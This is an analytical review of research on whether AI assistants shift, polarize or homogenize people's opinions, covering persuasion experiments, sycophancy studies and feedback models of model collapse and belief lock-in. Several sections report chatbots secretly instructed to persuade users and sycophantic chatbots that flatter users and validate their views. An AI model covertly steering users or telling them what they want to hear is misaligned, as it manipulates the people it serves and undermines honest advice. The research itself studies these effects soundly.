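A uniform shift in opinion can look like convergence when some people reach the end of the scale. If three people start at 10, 50 and 90 on a scale that ends at 100, and each becomes 20 points more favourable, the third can only record 100. The standard deviation falls from 32.7 to 28.7, or 12%, although nobody moved towards a common position. The same limit can also hide reinforcement, because someone already at the top of the scale cannot record a stronger view. *Confronting Core Issues*, an experiment on whether counterarguments polarize people, studied deeply held views, which people may already rate at the top of the usual scales. It therefore developed new measures of extremity and of how people defend their attitudes.

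People also react differently to the same conversation, which widens the spread of opinions. If people's changes are unrelated to their starting opinions, the variances add. For example, when a group's opinions have a standard deviation of 3 on a ten-point scale and then change by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.8, the new standard deviation is √(9 + 0.64), or about 3.1. A small rise in spread therefore doesn't prove that an assistant reinforced anyone's views.

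### Experiments that report an average shift

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on writing with AI that analysed people's texts and also asked for their own opinions. The 1,506 participants wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good for society in one group and bad in the other. The researchers had to repeat the instruction within the text, because the model's suggestions would otherwise support the opposite side when a writer argued strongly for it.

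In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that supported the assistant's position, and significantly more likely to say in a later survey that they held that position. The researchers put other material between the writing and the main survey question to make people less likely to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

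Participants were surveyed only after writing, so the experiment compares groups and doesn't show how any one person changed. The result could reflect either a uniform shift in opinion or convergence on the assistant's position. Jakesch and colleagues also chose a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views, and they deliberately made the assistant's bias strong. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how an assistant could affect opinions than of how assistants usually do.

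*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a later pair of experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for felons. It says that people's attitudes "converged" with the assistant's position, meaning that the average moved towards the assistant. This is persuasion, and it doesn't necessarily make people more like each other. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that one biased model could sway an entire population. That could happen, but people might still disagree with each other as much as before, around a different average.

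Persuasion of this kind may seldom happen outside an experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had American voters use it for everyday tasks for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbot argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

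| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the side argued | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it do so, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. But lack of opportunity can't fully explain the result. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. Passing mentions probably do little to persuade people. The sentences that named basic income had a median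 total of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Velez and colleagues report average shifts in opinion, not its spread. Their design still implies a kind of convergence, because the chatbot argued against each participant's position on basic income. The open conversation moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, which would bring the two groups about 0.64 closer together. A company promoting a policy would presumably argue for the same side with everybody, which would move the average but give no particular reason to expect the groups to converge.

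### Experiments that report how far apart people are

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured the spread of opinions directly in *DeliberationBench*. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of twelve topics, such as tax reform or ranked-choice voting, and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model for about ten minutes on average, while the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated a subset of 65 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

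The researchers chose these proposals because participants in earlier deliberative polls had also rated them. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the proposals in small groups and questions experts. After AI conversations, average ratings tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the polls, but the travel group showed no such pattern.

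The spread behaved differently:

| Change on a ten-point scale | AI conversations | Deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, US policy proposals | +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Standard deviation, proposals about chatbots | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | +0.03 | −0.31 |

The conversations therefore did not make people's views more alike. It is less certain that they made views more different, because the rise in standard deviation was significant compared with people's own earlier answers but not compared with the travel group (*p* = 0.07). In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a summary for general readers, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say only that the conversations did not reduce the variance, which is the safer conclusion.

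Hewitt and colleagues suggest that assistants may tell users what they want to hear, though they did not test this. The scatter described above could also explain the wider spread. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the US proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot ones. Changes that large could easily widen the spread by a tenth of a point even if the assistant did not tend to agree with users. The steady partisan gap fits scatter somewhat better. If assistants had mainly reinforced people's politics, Democrats and Republicans should have moved apart, at least on the proposals that divide them.

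The six models also had very similar effects on people's views, though a common push need not make people more alike.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found the opposite for decisions. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each did ten tasks from a set of thirty, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. For each task, they said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first chatted for up to four minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

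Chatting with the assistant brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, even though the assistant mostly supported whichever way each person leaned. Ten of the thirty tasks individually showed convergence and one showed divergence, by a lenient standard of significance. Of 249 experts given a description of the experiment, 82.3% predicted that AI advice would push people further apart.

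The 0.22 is the change in the gap between two group averages, which is different from the spread across everybody. If the two groups are the same size,

total variance = variance within the groups + (gap / 2)²

Suppose the total standard deviation and the gap are both 1. Narrowing the gap to 0.78 would reduce the total standard deviation by only 5%, and a rise of about 6% in the spread within each group would cancel out that reduction. The same equation helps interpret the *DeliberationBench* result. If the partisan gap stays the same while the total spread grows, the extra disagreement must be among people of the same party.

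The two experiments also differ in subject. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks have a correct answer, such as the size of a tax bill, and people who learn it will converge. But convergence did not differ significantly between these tasks and those that depend on taste or values, so correct answers cannot fully explain it. Only a few of the tasks resemble political questions, and people have probably spent longer thinking about taxes than about how many hours to train a hypothetical horse.

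### Extremity and certainty

Several experiments measure how extreme or how certain people are, which is easy to confuse with how far apart they are. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 people had short conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with an unmodified chatbot, and a fourth discussed cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and universal health care, and used newer models as well.

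Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation by having some chatbots agree or disagree without offering facts. One-sided facts caused most of the effect on attitudes, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This is encouraging for efforts to measure exposure, because researchers can count the facts on each side in a transcript.

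The results for unmodified chatbots are the most relevant to everyday use, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that these chatbots had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments. The results for the modified chatbots therefore show what would happen if developers made their assistants much more agreeable, or if users told them to be.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a seemingly opposite result. In an experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken each person's stated view on an issue such as housing or immigration, while a comparison group had a non-political conversation. The political conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that any strengthened a view.

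The limits of the rating scale may explain some of this conflict. People asked about an issue they care about often start out nearly certain, so their certainty can fall much further than it can rise. That can't explain why Rathje and colleagues found that views strengthened, unless their participants started out less sure. The one-sided facts might also have made their agreeable chatbots better than GPT-4 at strengthening views. No experiment has compared the two sets of instructions on the same people and topics.

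Neither result shows whether opinions converged. Someone can stay at 80 on rent caps while her confidence falls from 90% to 70%, and her opinion will be as far from her neighbour's as before. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people became more confident in their decisions even as those decisions became more alike.

Measuring how extreme beliefs are can also mislead, because people can become more extreme while moving closer together or further apart. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that people's beliefs in a fact-checking task clustered more at the ends of the scale after they saw an AI's response. Suppose three people rate a claim at 60, 75 and 90 on a 100-point scale. If they all move to 95, they agree. If they split between 5 and 95, they are much further apart than before. Their average distance from the middle is 45 points in both cases.

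A chatbot that agrees with its users can push them apart more directly when they are on opposite sides of the same dispute. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss real conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot that either did or did not take their side. People whose chatbot took their side were less willing to repair the relationship than people whose chatbot did not. If both parties to a quarrel consulted a chatbot that took their side, both would presumably be less willing to make up, but the study heard from only one side of each conflict. It also had no comparison group that decided without AI.

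### Chatbots that try to bring people together

Assistants can make people's opinions converge when designed to. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) told GPT-4o to move people towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which in the model's terms sets *m* to 4 for everyone. In the first experiment, 811 people discussed American support for Ukraine for up to six minutes. Polarization, measured as distance from the midpoint, was about 20 percentage points lower than in the comparison group, and the difference was still significant a month later.

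The comparison chatbot was called neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel validated and leave them more confident in their existing view. Some of the 20 points could therefore come from people in the comparison group becoming more sure of their views.

A second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who earned a dollar for changing their partner's mind, and with a plain list of arguments. All three reduced polarization by about 10 points, with no significant difference between them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found little evidence that a conversation persuades people much more than a single generic message. If that is right, the effect comes mostly from the arguments people see, and a score for the text might capture much of it.

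But the 10-point estimate is probably too high. Walter left out people who started at the midpoint and had no untreated control group. People rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and someone who first chose 7 can only change it by moving down, so some of the apparent moderation would have happened anyway. This does not affect the comparison between the three methods.

Convergence on policy is also different from people liking or understanding each other better. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), people talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. Their guesses about the other side's environmental views became more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and their warmth towards its members rose by 4.3 points out of 100. In a later study, most of the extra warmth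 had gone after a week.

The chatbots in that experiment were inaccurate. The one playing a Republican understated real Republicans' interest in green products by about 0.6 standard deviations. It still improved Democrats' guesses, because those had been off by about 1.5 standard deviations. So an answer can misrepresent a viewpoint and still bring readers closer to the truth, depending on what they believed before.

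### Why the results point in different directions

Much of the disagreement among studies comes from differences in what the chatbots were meant to do. A chatbot that argues for a middle position brings users' opinions closer together, while one that supports each user's existing view tends to entrench it. An ordinary assistant does a little of both, which may be why its effects are small and inconsistent. The studies also use different outcome measures, few of which show how far apart people's opinions were afterward.

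| Experiment | What the assistant did | Main outcome | Does it report distance between people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Suggested text for one side | Average opinion | No |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued against each user's view | Average shift towards the side argued | No, though the two camps' shifts imply a smaller gap |
| Rathje and colleagues | Agreed or disagreed with each user | Average extremity and certainty | No |
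| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Tried to strengthen or weaken each view | Average confidence | No |
| Walter | Argued for the midpoint | Average distance from the midpoint | Indirectly |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Gave advice that favoured the user's leaning | Gap between opposite-leaning groups | Yes, between two groups |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Discussed a policy topic | Average shift, compared with deliberative polls | Yes, across everyone and between parties |

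Whether opinions converge could depend on which assistant people choose. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots and saw disagreeable ones as biased, so those who most need a depolarizing chatbot may be the least likely to use one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked an extra-sycophantic assistant less than the standard one. These findings are compatible, since people may dislike both an assistant that argues with them and one that flatters them more than they are used to. In that case, developers have little commercial reason to move far in either direction.

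### What people saw and what they concluded

To find out whether a diversity metric predicts a change in belief, researchers need to measure both in the same people. None of these experiments measures both the full range of viewpoints and the spread of political beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann come closest. They listed 201 considerations that someone might weigh in the thirty tasks and had a language model mark which ones the assistant raised in each of 10,019 conversations. They could then compare the arguments people saw with the decisions those people made.

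On average, 62% of the considerations supported the person's initial leaning. An answer with that split has an effective number of 1.94 sides out of a possible 2, so by this metric it is almost perfectly balanced. But the same answer contains 63% more supporting considerations than opposing ones, which makes the advice seem much more slanted.

Decisions converged more when the assistant gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. This correlation may not be causal, because people influence what an assistant says to them. But the researchers also randomly assigned some conversations to an assistant instructed to be more sycophantic. Its arguments were more one-sided, and decisions converged less. This is the best evidence here that the balance of an answer affects how far apart people end up, though it is imperfect because the instruction also made the assistant more flattering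 and agreeable.

A balance score would nevertheless have been a poor guide to how using the assistant, compared with not using it, affected people's opinions. The advice was slanted towards what people already thought, yet it made their opinions converge. Opposing arguments were not more strongly linked with convergence than supporting ones. This counts against the obvious explanation, which is that people think of even fewer opposing arguments on their own, so even a slanted conversation broadens their view. If that were right, the opposing arguments would have been newer to people and should have had the stronger link.

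Conlon and Schwardmann favour a different explanation, in which people expect some flattery, discount it and learn from what remains. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* makes a similar assumption about users who expect the bias. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, which supports the discounting explanation. If it is right, the same answer could affect an experienced user and a newcomer differently, and a score based on the text alone would not show the difference.

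In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare for a discussion with a chatbot that opposed them, supported them or presented both sides. The opposing chatbot changed people's opinions the most, although a diversity metric would give the highest score to the one that presented both sides.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tracked how the positions of 266 participants and a chatbot changed as they discussed controversial topics. The participants barely changed their minds, but the chatbot moved towards their views, especially when it had personal information about them. Two people with opposite views would therefore read increasingly different responses, though their own beliefs had barely changed. A researcher who found that people's transcripts matched their opinions might conclude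 that the chatbot had persuaded them, when they had mostly influenced the chatbot.

Effects on a group may not be visible in individuals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes discussions in which an AI suggested messages to send and people could switch groups after each round. The researchers tracked the average distance between each person's stance and the stances of the people around her, which combines exposure and opinion in one number. How often a person used the suggestions was not significantly related to how her distance changed. The researchers think the AI worked through the network as a whole, since one person's message can affect whether someone else stays in the group.

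## Can small narrowing effects build up over time?

Most experiments on AI and opinion cover a single conversation, and the effects they find on how much people's opinions differ are small and inconsistent. These effects could still add up if they pushed in the same direction. Several mathematical models show how that could happen, but each depends on assumptions that researchers have barely tested on real people.

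The argument that small narrowing effects build up over time depends on feedback. People learn from an assistant and then write articles and posts that partly repeat its answers, and developers train the next model on that text. A view that few people hold appears less often in the new text, so it appears less often in the next model's answers, fewer people come across it, and it eventually disappears. If each round removed 1% of the remaining differences between people, 61% of the original differences would be left after fifty rounds and 13% after two hundred.

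Something similar happens to models trained on other models' output. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with first formalizing this "model collapse", which they demonstrated in a small language model. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, reproduces one of their examples. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation of the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

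The loop may not need retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) studies assistants that answer from retrieved documents they wrote. It adds that people can pass on a model's ideas in their own words. If a writer asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes her own article about them, software that detects AI-written text won't flag the article, even though the list came from the model.

### Five rounds by hand

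Suppose the three people who rated rent caps at 20, 50 and 80 now consult an assistant every round, and it always presents the average view, 50. Each time, everyone moves a tenth of the way towards it:

new view = 0.9 × old view + 0.1 × 50

The person at 20 moves to 23, then to 25.7, and the standard deviation shrinks by a tenth each round.

Now suppose that people also keep getting information from elsewhere. The tenant still pays her rent and talks to her neighbours, and on their own these experiences would keep her at her original view. In each round, she moves a tenth of the way towards the assistant and a tenth of the way back towards that view:

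new view = 0.8 × old view + 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × original view

| Round | Standard deviation, assistant only | Standard deviation, with outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 20.1 |
| 3 | 17.9 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| Long run | 0 | 12.2 |

The first round is identical in both columns, so researchers could not use a one-conversation experiment to distinguish a population heading for complete agreement from one that will keep half its differences. Even after five rounds, the gap between the columns is less than two points. In the long run, the share of the differences that remains is the outside pull divided by the sum of the two pulls, which here is 0.1/0.2, or half. If the outside pull were three times as strong as the assistant's, three quarters would remain.

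### Recommenders that learn from their own effects

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a feedback loop for recommenders. They studied change over time, which is also part of the strict definition of a filter bubble. In each simulation, 100 users with fixed tastes chose one item per round for 100 rounds, and ten new items arrived each round. Some recommenders learned from users' choices once, halfway through. Others retrained every round, so they increasingly learned from choices they had influenced.

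To measure homogenization, the researchers paired each user with the user the system considered most similar. For each pair, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items anyway, so the researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

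After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level of overlap. With constant retraining, the overlap rose above the ideal and kept rising, without a matching gain in how much users valued their items. This happened with all four realistic algorithms but not with random recommendations. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had become most like their partner's.

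Retraining determines the outcome in this simulation, but the simulated users also strongly favour items near the top of the list. A user picks the tenth item over the first only if it looks more than six times as good to her. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held when they modelled this preference in other ways.

*T-RECS* (2021) rebuilt the simulation from the published description and found qualitatively similar results. This replication is weaker evidence than it seems, because the description left some details open, such as whether new items stayed in a user's list, and the researchers chose the version whose results most resembled the originals.

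*T-RECS* also added creators who made more of whatever users chose. Each creator's output narrowed over time, even with random recommendations. With every recommender except the ideal one, the average distance between users' choices rose beyond what their tastes required. The paper calls this homogenization, although a greater distance means users' choices had become less alike.

### Cheap ideas from the middle

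In Peterson's model, people have a reason to resist narrowing. The model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people can do their own research, ask an AI, or do nothing. Research draws an idea from the whole curve, while asking the AI costs less but draws only from the middle. The latest 100 ideas make up public knowledge. People earn more for ideas that bring public knowledge closer to the truth, so finding a rare idea pays better when public knowledge has few of them.

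The model measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when the AI cost as much as research, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price. The paper describes the last gap as 3.2 times the first, but 0.40 is 4.4 times 0.09. The gap was smaller when people noticed more quickly that rare ideas had become valuable.

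The result depends on how much the AI leaves out as well as on price. By default, the AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which on a normal curve is about 45% of all ideas. When it omitted only ideas more than two standard deviations away, or about 5%, the effect was minimal. The default seems to leave out more than real assistants do, since Kirsten and colleagues could more than double the number of names a model gave just by asking for someone else.

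Collapse also requires each new generation to mistake current public knowledge for everything there is to know, so that even people who do their own research draw from the narrower curve. Without this generational turnover, public knowledge loses part of its tails and then stays stable. Peterson argues that information is useless if everyone thinks it is not worth looking up, and points out that societies have lost knowledge before, such as the Roman recipe for concrete. That is a fair point, but the model makes lost ideas very difficult to recover, and in reality a historian can sometimes recover one from an old book.

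*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) also finds that the outcome depends on the tails, here people with unusual preferences. In its model, each user decides how much effort to spend explaining what she wants. People with common tastes accept the AI's default output, while people with unusual tastes explain what they want. The next AI then learns from the results.

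If everyone uses the AI and nobody's taste lies beyond some fixed limit, all outputs eventually become identical. If there is always someone with a more extreme taste, the outputs never become identical, but their variety may still shrink towards zero. Variety survives if extreme tastes are common enough. The researchers could not prove what happens when tastes follow an ordinary bell curve. Simulations can't settle it, because a computer has to cut off the curve's tails, and that alone makes the outputs eventually become identical.

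In the simulations, the result changes when people can work without AI. As the AI's output becomes more uniform, the people with the most unusual tastes stop using it. Their own work then brings variety back into the training data, and homogenization comes and goes in cycles.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model beliefs directly. A group of people tries to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone gets a new, imprecise measurement and consults an assistant that has learned from everybody's beliefs. People treat the assistant's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it earlier.

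The outcome depends on trust, where 1 means giving another's belief as much weight as one's own. Let λ₁ be the assistant's trust in each person, λ₂ each person's trust in the assistant, and *N* − 1 the number of people. The group settles permanently on a false value if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and reaches the truth otherwise.

The left-hand side is the factor by which extra confidence changes each time it passes from the assistant to people and back. Suppose the assistant becomes slightly too confident. This raises each person's confidence by λ₂ times as much, and the assistant then learns from all *N* − 1 people with weight λ₁. If the product is 1.1, the extra confidence grows 10% each round trip and eventually outweighs the new measurements, which arrive at a steady rate. If the product is 0.9, the extra confidence fades. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough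 for lock-in.

The threshold is so low for an assistant with a billion users only because the assistant adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their beliefs instead, it would give each person a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the product would be just λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the assistant more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends.

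People in this model end up agreeing whether they are right or wrong. Enough measurements would lead them all to the true number, so a fall in diversity could reflect either learning or lock-in.

The researchers also looked for the loop in WildChat, a year of logs from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. It contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. They extracted the concepts from people's messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two random concepts were. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. For all concepts together, diversity fell with both models.

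The researchers expected diversity to start falling faster when the website switched to a newer version of a model, trained on more recent human data. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test. But a new version also has different abilities, so people may have brought it different tasks. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for who they were and when they wrote. All six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

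Even a clear result would not have shown that beliefs had converged. Someone who starts using a chatbot mainly to check her grammar will mention fewer political concepts to it without having changed her politics.

### One shared assistant or many personal ones

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* helps to separate the effect of sharing an assistant from the effect of retraining it. The model concerns writing style, but it has the same form as the example with rent caps:

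new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style]

Here α is how quickly people adapt and λ is how much they conform to the assistant. The run with outside information has α = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, and the run without it has α = 0.1 and λ = 1. If people keep using a shared assistant, λ determines how much of their differences remains, while α affects only how long the change takes.

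If everyone has the same λ, people end up exactly as far apart with a fixed assistant as with one that retrains on their writing. Retraining only moves the style they gather around, which weakens the simple feedback argument. However, retraining does add to the narrowing if something gets lost each time, such as the tails in Peterson's model.

For a personalised assistant, let ρ be the share of its new training data that comes from its own user, with the rest coming from everybody. The long-run distance between people is then 1/(1 − ρλ) times what it would be with a shared assistant. In the rent-cap example, the final standard deviation is 12.2 when ρ is 0 and 16.3 when it is 0.5. When ρ is 1, it is 24.5, and all the original differences are preserved.

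Personalisation may not protect people from false beliefs, however. In Qiu and colleagues' model, one person alone with her assistant can still lock in a false belief if λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1. Different people could then get stuck on different false beliefs, which would be closer to Pariser's filter bubbles than to homogenization.

*Linguistic Monoculture* also asks why people would conform. Suppose writers gain *b* from being easy to read, lose *c* from abandoning their own style, and gain θ from standing out. In the simplest case, each writer chooses

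λ = (*b* − θ) / (*b* − θ + *c*)

but the best choice for the group replaces θ with 2θ, because each writer's distinctive style also helps the others to stand out. If *b* is 3 and the other two are 1, writers choose a λ of 2/3, although all of them would be better off with 1/2. The researchers chose their parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from real writers.

### When language models play the people

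Some researchers simulate people with language models instead of equations. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with views on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The same model played an expert who summarised everyone's views and reported back to the group. After 200 rounds, the group's views on each topic had converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

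The simulated people are told how much to trust the expert and receive no new evidence about the topic, so they are very likely to converge. This set-up resembles the table's column without outside information. The extreme end points are more surprising, since simple averaging would have led to the middle.

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. The simulated people talked for seven rounds and remembered their last four exchanges. Some groups had an assistant that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. The researchers compared each group's final average opinion, on a five-point scale, with the average in discussions without an assistant.

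In mixed groups, a neutral assistant changed the average by 0.07 points, a disagreeing one by 0.12, and a disagreeing one that also knew the person's profile by 0.21. In groups of similar people, the neutral assistant had a larger effect, at 0.12 points. Grisold and Schneider suggest that the assistant interrupts the way like-minded people reinforce each other.

Their measure can't confirm this because it records the size of a change, but not its direction or whether people in a group moved closer together. Random differences between runs would also produce a positive number, so part of the smallest effect may be noise. The researchers present their findings as hypotheses to test on people.

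A comparison with real people suggests that such simulations exaggerate conformity. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used data from 341 people who had rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings and had a chance to revise their own. Twelve language models then role-played those people through the same steps.

The researchers correlated each person's distance from her peers with how far she then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55. The difference was statistically significant for eight of them. The models also changed their ratings more than people did.

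The models had only each person's demographic details and scores on a short personality test, and richer descriptions might make them more realistic. Proma and colleagues also tested only open models, not GPT-4.1 Nano. But even a modest exaggeration matters over many rounds. Even without outside information, if people in the rent-cap example moved 5% of the way towards the assistant each round instead of 10%, the standard deviation after five rounds would be 19.0 instead of 14.5.

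### How the assumptions compare with the evidence

The assumption with the most direct support is that people move towards what an AI tells them, and move further if they start further away. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which 377 Americans gave 60,252 pairs of estimates, one before and one after an AI recommended the answer "over 21" or "under 21". On average, their beliefs moved towards the recommendation. People who already leaned strongly that way hardly moved, while those who had been confident of the opposite moved more. But people may be less willing to change their political beliefs than a guess about whether something is over 21.

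There is much less evidence on whether people correct the AI or stop looking for information themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could copy from an AI that tracked the population's average. The outcome improved when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after copying failed. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines another model of knowledge collapse, in which AI replaces human effort. It concludes that the result depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI. The researchers who built the model did not measure that response.

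Model collapse also depends on whether developers keep the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), cited by Castro and colleagues, found that models avoid collapse when AI-written text is added to the original human text instead of replacing it. Developers can keep old books and web pages, so complete replacement seems unlikely.

So far, model output has not narrowed as the feedback argument predicts. Wright and colleagues found that the variety of claims rose over time in three of the four model families they followed. Better training or longer answers could be hiding a feedback effect, but any such effect has been too weak to outweigh them. Diversity also rose among GPT-3.5 conversations in WildChat, and AI conversations in *DeliberationBench* did not bring people's policy views closer together. Both findings count against a general collapse.

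The most important unknown is how quickly an assistant's influence fades between conversations, because that determines whether the next conversation adds to it. The evidence is mixed. The effects soon faded among Spotify listeners and the participants studied by Lira Luttges and colleagues, but the effects of Walter's chatbot lasted at least a month.

Velez and colleagues came closest to testing accumulation in an eight-week experiment with covert persuasion, where the effects of passing remarks on one subject did not build up. The experiment did not test years of use, or what happens when everyone a person talks to uses the same assistant.

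## When is a loss of diversity a harm?

If an assistant made people's beliefs more alike, that would not necessarily be bad. Suppose half of a town believes that antibiotics cure colds and half knows that they don't. After a year of asking an assistant about their symptoms, 90% of people know the truth and 10% still believe in antibiotics. The effective number of views was 2 and is now

exp(−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.38

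By this measure, the town has lost almost a third of its diversity, but most of us would call the change an improvement. The score would also be 1.38 if 90% had come to believe the falsehood instead, because the formula uses only the size of each group.

Now suppose the town is evenly split over whether housing policy should put current tenants or newcomers first. The assistant's answers assume that current tenants matter more, and a year later 90% of people agree. The effective number again falls from 2 to 1.38, but this time nobody has corrected a mistake, and newcomers have lost most of their supporters. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that when people's values differ, a model that gives uniform answers can represent only some of them.

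Whether people converge on a fact or a value doesn't always determine whether the loss of diversity is a harm. People came to agree that slavery is wrong, which is a value judgment, and hardly anyone regrets that convergence. People can also converge on a fact for a bad reason. If the townspeople would have believed whatever the assistant told them about antibiotics, they were lucky that it was right.

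Even so, the type of question is a useful place to start. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into eight types according to what ought to vary. The answer should not vary when someone asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country. Answers to a maths problem can use different methods but should reach the same result, and answers to a request for advice can express different views. The researchers also asked people whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. An embedding measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's judgements for advice and opinions, but only 0.43 for questions with one correct answer. These figures are rough because each type had 15 pairs. A question about rent caps would also be hard to classify, because it mixes facts about housing construction with value judgements about who deserves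 help.

### Disagreement as a means to better inquiry

One argument from the philosophy of science for preserving disagreement is that people rarely notice an assumption everyone around them shares. If every economist judged rent caps by the number of new flats, perhaps none would ask what happens to a tenant who can stay near her job, and better data on flats wouldn't help. The philosopher Helen Longino therefore argues that knowledge belongs to communities more than to individuals. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* explains that, on this view, people who start from different assumptions are better at spotting and revising them.

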